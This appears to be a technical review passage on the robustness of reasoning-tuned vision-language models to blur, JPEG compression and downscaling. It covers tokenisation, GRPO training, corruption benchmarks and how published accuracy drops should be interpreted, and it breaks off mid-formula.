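# Robustness of reasoning-tuned vision-language models to blurred, compressed and low-resolution images

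## Image corruption, reasoning models and how robustness is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photo of a receipt and ask for the total. Many developers now train these models further, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering and is rewarded for correct answers. These reasoning-tuned models tend to score higher than their predecessors on tests with clean images, such as geometry diagrams and exam figures.

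The images people send are often damaged. A phone moves during the exposure, a messaging app saves the picture at low JPEG quality, or a website shrinks it. Researchers call such a change a corruption when it degrades the image without changing the question or its correct answer. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on corrupted images. Whether accuracy gains on clean images carry over to corrupted ones depends partly on what the corruption removes before the model starts to reason, and partly on what the training rewards.

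### How an image reaches the language model

The service that hosts a model may resize an image before the model receives it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured this resizing for seven models from four vendors. For recent Claude models, the service shrinks an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 drone photo arrives about 6 pixels wide.

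The model then cuts the image into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network that processes images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small projector network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the units in which the language model receives words. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, write the route from image to tokens in one line:

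$$K = P(E(\text{patchify}(I)))$$

Here $I$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $K$ the visual tokens. The language model takes $K$ and the question and generates its answer one token at a time.

Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its projector merges each 2 by 2 block of patch features into one visual token, so one token covers 32 by 32 pixels (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens.

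A chart 1,280 pixels wide and 1,024 high becomes 1,280 tokens, so a vertical-axis label reading 0.85 in digits 12 pixels tall can fall entirely inside one token.

Downscaling does the most damage to this label. At half the width and height, the digits are 6 pixels tall and the chart is down to 320 tokens; at a quarter, they are 3 pixels tall and 80 tokens remain. Vohra and Xu tested their models on reading random five-character codes in black on white. On the smallest canvas, every model could read half the codes when the letters were 6 pixels tall, but none could when they were much shorter than 4 pixels. The half-size label is therefore borderline, and the quarter-size label is probably unreadable, since enlarging the small file does not restore the lost strokes.

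The number of visual tokens a model uses for a smaller image depends on the model's design. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models from the Qwen family and from InternVL, another open series, at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*. The number of visual tokens grew substantially with image size in the Qwen models but changed little in InternVL.

Blurring does not change the number of tokens, so the blurred chart still yields 1,280. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This makes it a low-pass filter, which preserves gradual changes in brightness but flattens abrupt ones, such as the edge of a pen stroke. The chart's bars and colours are still there, but at this size only a pixel or two of white separates an 8 from a 6. Once that gap fills with grey, the label could be 0.85 or 0.65.

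Low-quality JPEG compression does similar harm in a different way. JPEG splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and represents each as a weighted mixture of coarse and fine patterns. At low quality, it rounds the weights of many fine patterns to zero, which smears strokes and creates false edges along the block borders.

Experiments support the explanation that corruption removes fine detail. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how well models recognise typography, Gemini 3 Flash lost 17.3 percentage points under blur, while colour recognition stayed above 90% even under severe corruption. Recognising letter shapes requires fine detail that recognising colours does not. This detail still matters after the image is encoded. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that filtering the finest band of spatial detail out of the visual tokens inside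 the language model reduced performance most on text and chart tasks and less on general knowledge. Text also has to be larger to be readable in degraded images. Tang and Shin put the height at which reading degrades at about 5 pixels for clean digital text and about 20 pixels for text filmed in real scenes, where distance, motion blur and video compression combine.

The language model can sometimes infer text that is unreadable in the image. Tang and Shin point out that "Nutrition Facts" is almost always followed by "Calories", which helps the model interpret a blurred food package. On the chart, if the neighbouring labels, 0.80 and 0.90, are still legible, the model can work out 0.85 without reading it. If those labels are illegible too, any reasoning that uses the value depends on a guess.

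A larger language model does not seem to make up for the missing detail. Zhao and colleagues fitted the error rate as

$$L = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the language model, $R$ the number of visual tokens, $e_\infty$ the error that remains at any scale, and the other letters fitted constants. The two terms add, so a larger $N$ does nothing to the error that comes from a small $R$. A version that multiplied the two fitted worse, with a squared error 53% higher. This is evidence about size, though, and training a model to reason is a different intervention.

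### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

After pretraining, Qwen3-VL is fine-tuned on long worked solutions, then distilled from stronger models, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. In the basic method, the developer collects questions whose answers a program can check, and the model samples several complete answers to each, called rollouts, which include the reasoning. In *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. Training then makes the words in rewarded rollouts more probable and the words in the others less probable.

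The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for text-only mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO does without that model and instead compares each rollout with others for the same question. Developers soon applied GRPO to images as well, and *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) reviews several examples, including Visual-RFT, Vision-R1, R1-VL and VLM-R1.

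For a question $q$ with image $I$, the model as it stood before the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout gets an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{G\,T_i}\right]$$

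where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, so that the double sum averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. The clipped term for each token is

$$C_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid I, q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid I, q, o_{i,<t})}$$

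The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the model's current probability for token $t$ of rollout $i$ with the probability it gave when it produced that token. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a correct rollout more probable stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more probable than before, and making a token in a wrong rollout less probable stops improving it once the token is 20% less probable. The last term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model close to a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; Liu and colleagues leave it out. Both probabilities in the ratio depend on the image $I$, so training with corrupted images requires choosing which version of the image to use for each.

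Suppose the model samples 8 rollouts for one chart question and 3 are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$ = 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 gives a standard deviation of 0.518 and advantages of +1.21 and −0.72.

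If all 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1, and both the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean are 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), so that the advantage is zero instead of undefined. Every clipped term in the objective is then zero, and the rollouts don't push the model in any direction. The same happens when all 8 are wrong, so the model learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard for it.

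Nearly unanimous groups, by contrast, produce large advantages because their standard deviation is small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this bias. If only 1 of 8 rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of 8 with rewards of 0 and 1.

This arithmetic can reinforce guessing on corrupted images. If an image is so damaged that every rollout fails, the question drops out of training. But if the question offers four options, eight blind guesses include at least one correct answer about 90% of the time, and training reinforces correct answers more strongly when there are fewer of them. Liu and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice training questions as free-form ones partly to prevent guessing. They also froze the vision encoder, so training could not teach it to keep details it discards from a blurred label.

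### KL divergence and teacher forcing

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It is zero when the two are identical, grows as they differ more, and depends on their order. If a model gives "0.85" a probability of 0.9 and "0.65" a probability of 0.1 on the clean chart, and 0.5 each on the blurred one, the divergence is 0.37 with the clean distribution as $P$ and 0.51 with the blurred distribution as $P$.

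Teacher forcing means feeding the model an existing answer and reading the probability it assigns to each word, without sampling a new answer. GRPO uses it because the numerator of the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for words the older version generated.

Together, the two let a developer directly compare two views (versions) of one image. The developer can take the model's answer for the clean chart, feed it back with the blurred chart, and compute the KL divergence at every word.

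### The ImageNet-C protocol

Most corruption tests descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test image classifiers, models that only name the object in a picture. The researchers applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The types fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital. The digital category includes pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 corruptions in all.

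Under the protocol, developers should not train on the test corruptions, because a network that has fitted them will look more robust than it is. For example, earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with other blurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruption types, one per category, for tuning and model selection. The rule against training on test corruptions led to the distinction between seen corruptions, which appear in a model's training data, and unseen ones, which do not.

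Researchers who test vision-language models have kept the structure of corruption types and severity levels but changed the scale. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses 42 types at three recalibrated severities, plus 7 on-or-off changes such as a vertical flip, for 133 settings in total. The training method in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight types at five levels numbered 0.2 to 1.0. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) applies a single Gaussian blur, which Erol places near severity 2 on the ImageNet-C scale. A severity number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which study it comes from. It is also a poor guide for comparing corruption types, since a mild level of one can reduce accuracy more than a severe level of another.

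The 2019 rule has also loosened. Several newer methods train on ImageNet-C-style corruptions, so a robustness figure needs a note on whether training included the test corruption types.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on corrupted images is the share of answers a model gets right after the images are damaged. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. The share of clean accuracy retained is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Papers report all three as robustness, but the same models can rank differently on each. The numbers below are invented.

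| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64% | 56% | 8 points | 87.5% |
| Reasoning-tuned model | 80% | 62% | 18 points | 77.5% |
| Small model | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 75% |

The reasoning-tuned model has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, which makes it the best choice for processing blurred receipts, but it also has the largest drop from its clean accuracy. Its advantage over the base model shrinks from 16 points on clean images to 6 on corrupted ones, so only part of the gain from the extra training carried over. The small model loses fewer points than the reasoning-tuned model but retains a smaller share of its clean accuracy, because it started from a lower score.

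Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same split in real networks. For each of the 15 corruption types, they summed a network's errors over the five severities and divided by the sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, then averaged the results. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, a clear improvement. When they counted only the errors that corruption added to each network's clean error, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its advantage on corrupted images came from making fewer errors overall.

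Vision-language models can answer many questions without the image, so Saxena and colleagues also ran each test with the image removed. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench, a general test of visual perception and reasoning, and 42.0% without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, it scored 35.2% and 23.8%. A corruption that wiped out every MMMU-Pro image would therefore leave the model with 68% of its clean accuracy, and it would seem fairly robust despite getting nothing from the images. To correct for this, they divide the drop in accuracy by the gain that the image provides. A drop of 5 points is then 10% of the gain on MMBench and 44% on MMMU-Pro.

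The choice of test images also affects the measured drop in accuracy. Erol blurred only 100 images, all of which both of his models had originally answered correctly. Clean accuracy is therefore 100%, so the drop in points equals the percentage of correct answers lost, and no answer can change from wrong to right. Each model lost 3 points, which is not directly comparable to a drop over a whole benchmark.

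### Accidental damage and deliberate attacks

Blur, compression and downscaling happen by accident, whereas an attacker alters an image to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich formally distinguish robustness to these two kinds of change. They define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change tailored to that model.

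A model that is robust to common corruptions is not necessarily robust to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that networks can resist random noise and remain open to attack. The two kinds of robustness are still somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it still made a classifier's predictions markedly steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

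## How much accuracy vision-language models lose on corrupted images

Accuracy drops in published tests range from nothing to about 34 points. The size of the drop depends mostly on the type of corruption and the kind of question, and much less on the model. Strong JPEG compression barely changes a model's answers to general questions about pictures. Shifting an image's colour channels by five pixels, which a person would notice mainly as coloured fringes, can make a model lose more than 40% of its accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

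### Warping, blur and compression on general questions

Saxena and colleagues tested the most corruption types, 49. Their main comparison covers nine models from four open families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 3. Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from the harder MMMU-Pro with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning.

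Most mild corruptions had little effect on accuracy. At the lowest severity on MMBench, accuracy fell by one point or less in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption type. The main exception was mild glass blur, which moves pixels short distances at random and smooths the picture. It lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro.

The largest losses came at the highest severity, from elastic distortion and upsampling. Elastic distortion warps an image as if it were printed on a stretched rubber sheet, and upsampling enlarges it by interpolating new pixels between the old ones. On MMBench, elastic distortion lowered the nine models' accuracy by 23 to 29 points, and upsampling lowered it by 26 to 34.

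The table shows average accuracy drops on MMBench, in points, for the two families with three models each. Each cell lists the drops at the mild, middle and strong settings, in that order.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality 80, 50, 20) | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
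| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |

Saving an image as a JPEG at quality 20 makes it look blocky but lowered these models' accuracy by well under a point. Glass blur that a person might overlook lowered it by at least ten times as much. Glass blur becomes less harmful as its setting rises. The setting controls the width of the smoothing, so a higher one may smooth away the jagged edges left by the displaced pixels.

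In 30% of the pairings of model and corruption type on MMBench, and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a milder level of corruption lowered accuracy more than a stronger one. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that every model received identical corrupted images, and they argue that these reversals therefore reflect real model behaviour. But fixed seeds do not make up for a small test, and one point on MMMU-Pro is only about five questions. Images also add only 12 points on average to what the models score there without them. Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than its clean result in about three quarters of the corrupted settings, which looks more like noise than a benefit from corruption.

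Accuracy can also fall only slightly even when a larger share of answers changes. At the highest corruption severity on MMMU-Pro, 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 1.7 points.

Warping hurts accuracy more than damage that looks worse to people. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder processes images in small patches, and learns during training what patches of ordinary images look like. Compression and dimming change a patch's pixel values but leave its edges roughly in place. Warping and displaced pixels move edges within a patch or across its border, so the patch may look little like those in the training images. People take in the whole shape and barely notice a shift of a few pixels.

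They offer this as a hypothesis, without an experiment that isolates it, and the results for noise fit it badly. Strong shot noise, the grain in photos taken in the dark, leaves every edge in place, but it still lowered Gemma's accuracy by 13 points and InternVL's by 12, compared with 5 for Qwen.

The upsampling result needs particular caution. Smooth enlargement keeps all the detail of the original, so it should do less harm than shrinking, yet shrinking images to 15% of their size lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family. Saxena and colleagues list the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but not what they did with the enlarged picture. If they cropped it back to its original frame, only 44%, 11% and 3% of the scene would remain, which would explain the steep rise in the table better than interpolation does. Elastic distortion is safer evidence that the models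 are fragile to warping, because it leaves most of the content in the frame.

Two of the on-or-off changes, flipping the picture vertically and inverting its colours, lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 and 10.1 points respectively. Either change can alter the correct answer to a question about position or colour, so part of the loss comes from models being marked wrong for correctly describing the altered picture.

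### Text, charts and tables

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 questions about images full of text. Of these questions, 482 concern documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and similar material, and 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Sixteen of the systems are vision-language models, and the other two are pipelines in which one program extracts the text and a language model answers from that text alone.

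Their pilot study, which they ran to choose corruption types, gives the clearest evidence that visible damage is a poor guide to lost accuracy. They applied 18 types to 100 questions and adjusted each type until the damaged images lay at the same four distances from the originals. The distance was LPIPS, a neural-network measure designed to track how different two images look to people. Averaged over six models, the share of clean accuracy lost was:

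| Corruption | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Elastic distortion | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Frost | 2% |

At matched visible damage, the worst corruption therefore did more than twenty times the harm of the mildest.

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues kept glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, each at three severities. They dropped pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength, and JPEG compression was not among the candidates. They also favoured corruptions that separated robust models from fragile ones. The results therefore cover fairly harmful corruptions, which Cheng and colleagues do not present as a simulation of everyday photos.

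Mean retention is the share of clean accuracy a model keeps, capped at 1 in each setting and averaged over all 15 settings. Worst-case retention is the share it keeps in the most harmful setting. A combined index takes the cube root of the product of clean accuracy and the two retention measures, so a low value in any of the three lowers the index. On the document set, Gemini 3 Flash has a clean accuracy of 0.807, mean retention of 0.986 and worst-case retention of 0.920, which gives an index of 0.901.

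Models lost more accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams than on documents. Worst-case retention averaged 0.83 on the document set and 0.68 on the chart set. Mean retention differed much less, at 0.94 and 0.91 when averaged over the 18 systems, so the extra loss on charts is concentrated in a few settings.

Colour shift is one of the main corruptions that reduce accuracy. It moves the red, green and blue layers of the image a few pixels in separate random directions, so a thin black line on a white chart becomes several coloured lines side by side. At the highest severity, several models lost more than 40% of the accuracy they had on clean images. A number in a table cell also often lacks the surrounding context that helps a model work out a smudged word in a letter.

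High accuracy on clean images did not guarantee high accuracy on corrupted ones. On the chart set, the reasoning-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean accuracy, 78.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 71.5%. In its worst corruption setting, Qwen kept 0.62 of its clean accuracy and fell to about 49%, while Gemini kept 0.86 in its own worst setting and fell to about 62%.

A model that keeps less of its clean accuracy on corrupted images can still be the better choice. On documents, GPT-5.2 kept 80% of its clean accuracy in the worst setting, while the older GPT-5.1 kept 88%. But GPT-5.2 was 14 points more accurate on clean images, so it still led by about 6 points in the worst setting.

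Larger models were not reliably more robust either. In the InternVL3.5 family, the model with 14 billion parameters had higher worst-case retention on charts than the one with 38 billion, 0.74 against 0.65. Multiplying retention by clean-image accuracy puts both models near 40% accuracy in their worst setting, so the larger model loses its advantage there but does not fall clearly behind. The 95% interval for the larger model's retention runs from 0.56 to 0.73, and rankings this close could easily change with another set of questions.

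Real photos often combine several kinds of damage. In a small trial with GPT-5.1 on the document set, Cheng and colleagues paired corruptions at medium severity. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of their separate losses. The loss from colour shift and snow together was about equal to the sum, and the loss from some weaker pairs was smaller than the sum. Results for one model don't support a general rule, but they show that single-corruption tests can understate the loss on an image that is both pixelated and partly covered.

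### Low-resolution images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of image size in *Res-Bench*. They collected 1,200 questions with images more than 1,344 pixels on each side, and discarded any question that two strong models could both answer without the image. They then shrank every image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. The table gives accuracy in percent at five of these sizes for four of the eight models.

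| Model | 112 px | 224 px | 448 px | 672 px | 1,344 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 40.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

Reducing images from 1,344 to 672 pixels lowered these models' accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Most of the loss came below 448 pixels, and it reached 14 to 24 points at 112 pixels. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are dated.

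Of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL scored highest on the largest images and lowest on the smallest. Li and colleagues connect this to how models process images. Qwen2.5-VL processes an image at its original size, while InternVL2.5 cuts it into tiles and adds a thumbnail. Li and colleagues found that models that keep the original size tend to be more accurate on large images and lose more accuracy on small ones. This is consistent with the difference in visual token counts that Zhao and colleagues measured between the two model families.

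The trade-off may not hold for newer versions. When Saxena and colleagues shrank MMBench images to 15% of their size, the Qwen3-VL models lost 4.9 points and the InternVL3.5 models lost 9.7.

Part of the loss on tiny images seems to come from the small input size itself, apart from the missing detail. Li and colleagues found that adding blank white margins, which carry no information, helped up to a moderate size and hurt beyond it. Super-resolution, which enlarges the picture with a model that fills in plausible detail, helped more.

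The stability score deserves less weight than the accuracies because it adds up every change in accuracy between neighbouring image sizes, so a model that improves steadily with resolution counts as unstable. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst score, 0.299, but 0.237 of that is its net gain in accuracy from the smallest size to the largest.

### Scientific images and compressed models

Smaller studies report mostly modest losses, and some of their numbers are too noisy to use. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice chemistry and mathematics questions with images. They applied Gaussian blur, low contrast, rotation of up to 20 degrees and centre cropping, each at four strengths, and averaged the results.

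On the chemistry questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 85.1% to 80.3% for GPT-4.1, and from 85.1% to 84.0% for InternVL2.5-8B. The same three models lost between 1 and 2.5 points on the mathematics set.

InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy fell to 42.8% when Rehman and Shafique removed growing portions of the chemistry image from one side, while GPT-4.1 averaged 70.0%. The small model had performed well on degraded images, so a test that mixes degraded images with images missing content would hide this weakness.

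Rehman and Shafique's harder chemistry set, MMJEE, provides almost no evidence about robustness. No model exceeded 22% on clean images, and five of the seven scored slightly higher on corrupted ones. Every clean score is a multiple of 1/46, which suggests that the test has 46 questions, each worth about 2 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on the clean images. Rehman and Shafique got the same result in repeated runs and decline to name a single cause. Because the test is multiple choice, a problem with the prompt or answer format is hard to rule out, even though some questions require several letters. Such a problem could also have affected Claude's 15-point drop on the easier chemistry set, the largest drop in the study.

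Developers often store a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 so that it fits on a phone or a small graphics card. Erol tested whether this makes the model more sensitive to blur. Under mild Gaussian blur, the accuracy of the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 100% to 97% on the 100 test images, while the 16-bit version stayed at 97%. Erol takes this as a sign that 4-bit storage adds 3 points of blur sensitivity.

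A simpler possible explanation for the 4-bit version's larger drop is the selection of images, since that version started at 100% by design and both versions finished at the same accuracy. A smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 81% to 77%, and SmolVLM2, with 500 million, lost 3 points. The 95% interval for each 3-point drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the experiment cannot show which of these models lost more accuracy, or whether some of them lost any.

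### Why some studies find models fairly robust

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, describe vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, citing earlier work. They therefore tested seven that affect the models more: four kinds of noise, motion blur, defocus blur and snow. The models had to pick the main object in a photo from 15 classes, such as dog, bus and chair.

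The accuracy of LLaVA-NEXT, an open model from 2024, fell from 94.1% on clean images to an average of 87.3% on corrupted ones. It dropped by 1.2 points with snow, 3.6 with motion blur, 7.3 with defocus blur and 11.1 with Gaussian noise. The older LLaVA-1.5 lost 2.8 points on average, and the even older InstructBLIP lost 0.5.

These results conflict less with the larger losses than they seem to, partly because the tasks differ in how much fine detail the answer needs. A blurred photo of a dog still shows its outline, its colour and the grass around it, and any one of these may be enough to choose "dog" over "bus". A small chart label such as 0.85 has far fewer clues.

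The same blur is mild on one task and severe on another. Cheng and colleagues' main test used motion blur of 5 to 7 pixels, chosen to approximate their pilot, in which motion blur reduced accuracy on text questions by 29% relative to clean images. Saxena and colleagues found that the InternVL3.5 models lost 0.7 points on MMBench with a 5-pixel blur and 3.1 points with a 9-pixel blur. The two tests also used different models and image sizes, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without the difference in task.

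The size of the drop also depends on which corruptions a test includes. Chandhok and colleagues did not test glass blur, elastic distortion or pixelation, which are among the most harmful types in the other tests. Answer format also has an effect, because a model that can no longer make out the picture still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Most questions in the test by Cheng and colleagues require a specific word or number, which is harder to guess.

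Chandhok and colleagues conclude that some models look robust to corruption partly because they make poor use of visual information in their answers, even on clean images. They trained simple classifiers directly on the output of each model's vision encoder to measure how much information about the object it contained. For BLIP-2, an early model without instruction training, the classifier was right 98% of the time on clean photos, while the model's own written answers were right only 38% of the time. Corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.8 points and left that of the written answers at 38%.

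Evidence is most limited for JPEG compression of small text. The near-zero accuracy losses from JPEG compression were measured on MMBench, where most questions can be answered from larger features of the picture. Cheng and colleagues did not test JPEG compression, so their results cannot show whether models also lose almost no accuracy on heavily compressed receipts or charts.

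## Does reinforcement learning make the models more fragile?

Most published accuracy drops were measured on models as their developers released them, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A reasoning-tuned model that loses 15 points on blurred charts might have lost 15 points before the training too. To isolate the effect, researchers need to test the same model on the same corrupted images before and after the training. In the most direct comparison of this kind, ordinary GRPO made the model slightly more accurate on corrupted images, but this gain was only a small fraction of its gain on clean images.

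### One model before and after GRPO

*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning Against Visual Degradation* (2026), which introduced the ROMA training method, compares Qwen3-VL-8B with a copy trained with ordinary GRPO on clean images, which serves as a baseline for ROMA. The researchers tested both models on clean images and at the highest corruption severity. They report results separately for seen corruptions, which are the types ROMA trains on, and unseen ones. The GRPO copy had trained on neither group.

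| | Clean | Seen corruptions | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before GRPO | 66.8% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after GRPO | 68.9% | 59.2% | 54.0% |
| Gain from GRPO | 2.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

After GRPO, the accuracy drop caused by corruption widened from 7.9 points (66.8 − 58.9) to 9.7 points (68.9 − 59.2) on the seen types, and from 13.4 to 14.9 points on the unseen types. But the trained model still beat the original in every column. The researchers describe reasoning-tuned models as brittle, which in these numbers can only mean that most of the gain from training disappears on corrupted images. Someone who processes badly damaged scans would gain about half a point by switching to the trained model, instead of two.

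Part of the widening comes from the trained model's higher clean accuracy, because a model that keeps a fixed share of its clean accuracy loses more points when that accuracy is higher. On the seen types, the original model kept 88.2% of its clean accuracy (58.9/66.8). If the trained model had kept the same share, it would have scored 60.8%, about a point and a half more than it did. On the unseen types, the same calculation gives 55.1%, against a measured 54.0%. So the gain from training shrank by more than the general loss of accuracy explains.

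The share of the gain that survives is uncertain because the gain on clean images is only 2.1 points. If the trained model had scored half a point higher on the seen types, 38% of the gain would have survived instead of 14%. The gain is small partly because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning, so the table shows the effect of a further round.

An accuracy gain from training can also vanish on damaged images without the model getting any worse at handling damage. The questions a model newly solves after training are presumably harder than those it could already answer, and harder questions about charts or diagrams tend to depend on more details. If blur leaves each detail legible with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a question that needs one detail can still be answered 90% of the time, but a question that needs five can be answered only 0.9⁵ = 59%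 of the time. If training mostly adds these harder questions to the ones the model can solve, its accuracy falls more under blur even if it reads each detail as well as before. Average accuracy over a whole test cannot separate this effect from a real loss of robustness, but comparing the models from before and after training only on questions that both answer correctly on clean images would separate them.

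### GRPO models that lose almost nothing

Cui, Yang and Zhu, in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, report much smaller drops. They used plain GRPO models as baselines for a method meant to lower a model's stated confidence when the image is poor. From clean images to severe corruption, average accuracy over six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge fell from 63.0% to 61.8% for the GRPO-only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 52.7% to 50.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version, and from 43.7% to 43.6% for InternVL3.5-8B.

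These baselines show that a GRPO-trained model can be steady under corruption, but not whether GRPO caused or preserved that steadiness, because the results don't include the models before training. The small drops are still hard to reconcile with the 10 to 15 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost, though several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The choice of corruptions probably matters most. Cui, Yang and Zhu used fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and three kinds of noise, but not blur, pixelation or downscaling. Each test image also received one of these eight types at random, so the average dilutes the effect of the harmful ones. If elastic distortion lowered scores by 25 points, as strong elastic distortion did for Qwen3-VL on MMBench, it would lower the average by only about 3. Their "severe" result averages the top three of five severity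 levels, whereas the ROMA comparison uses only the top one.

All six tests are multiple choice, and the amount of damage that lucky guesses hide is easy to estimate. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

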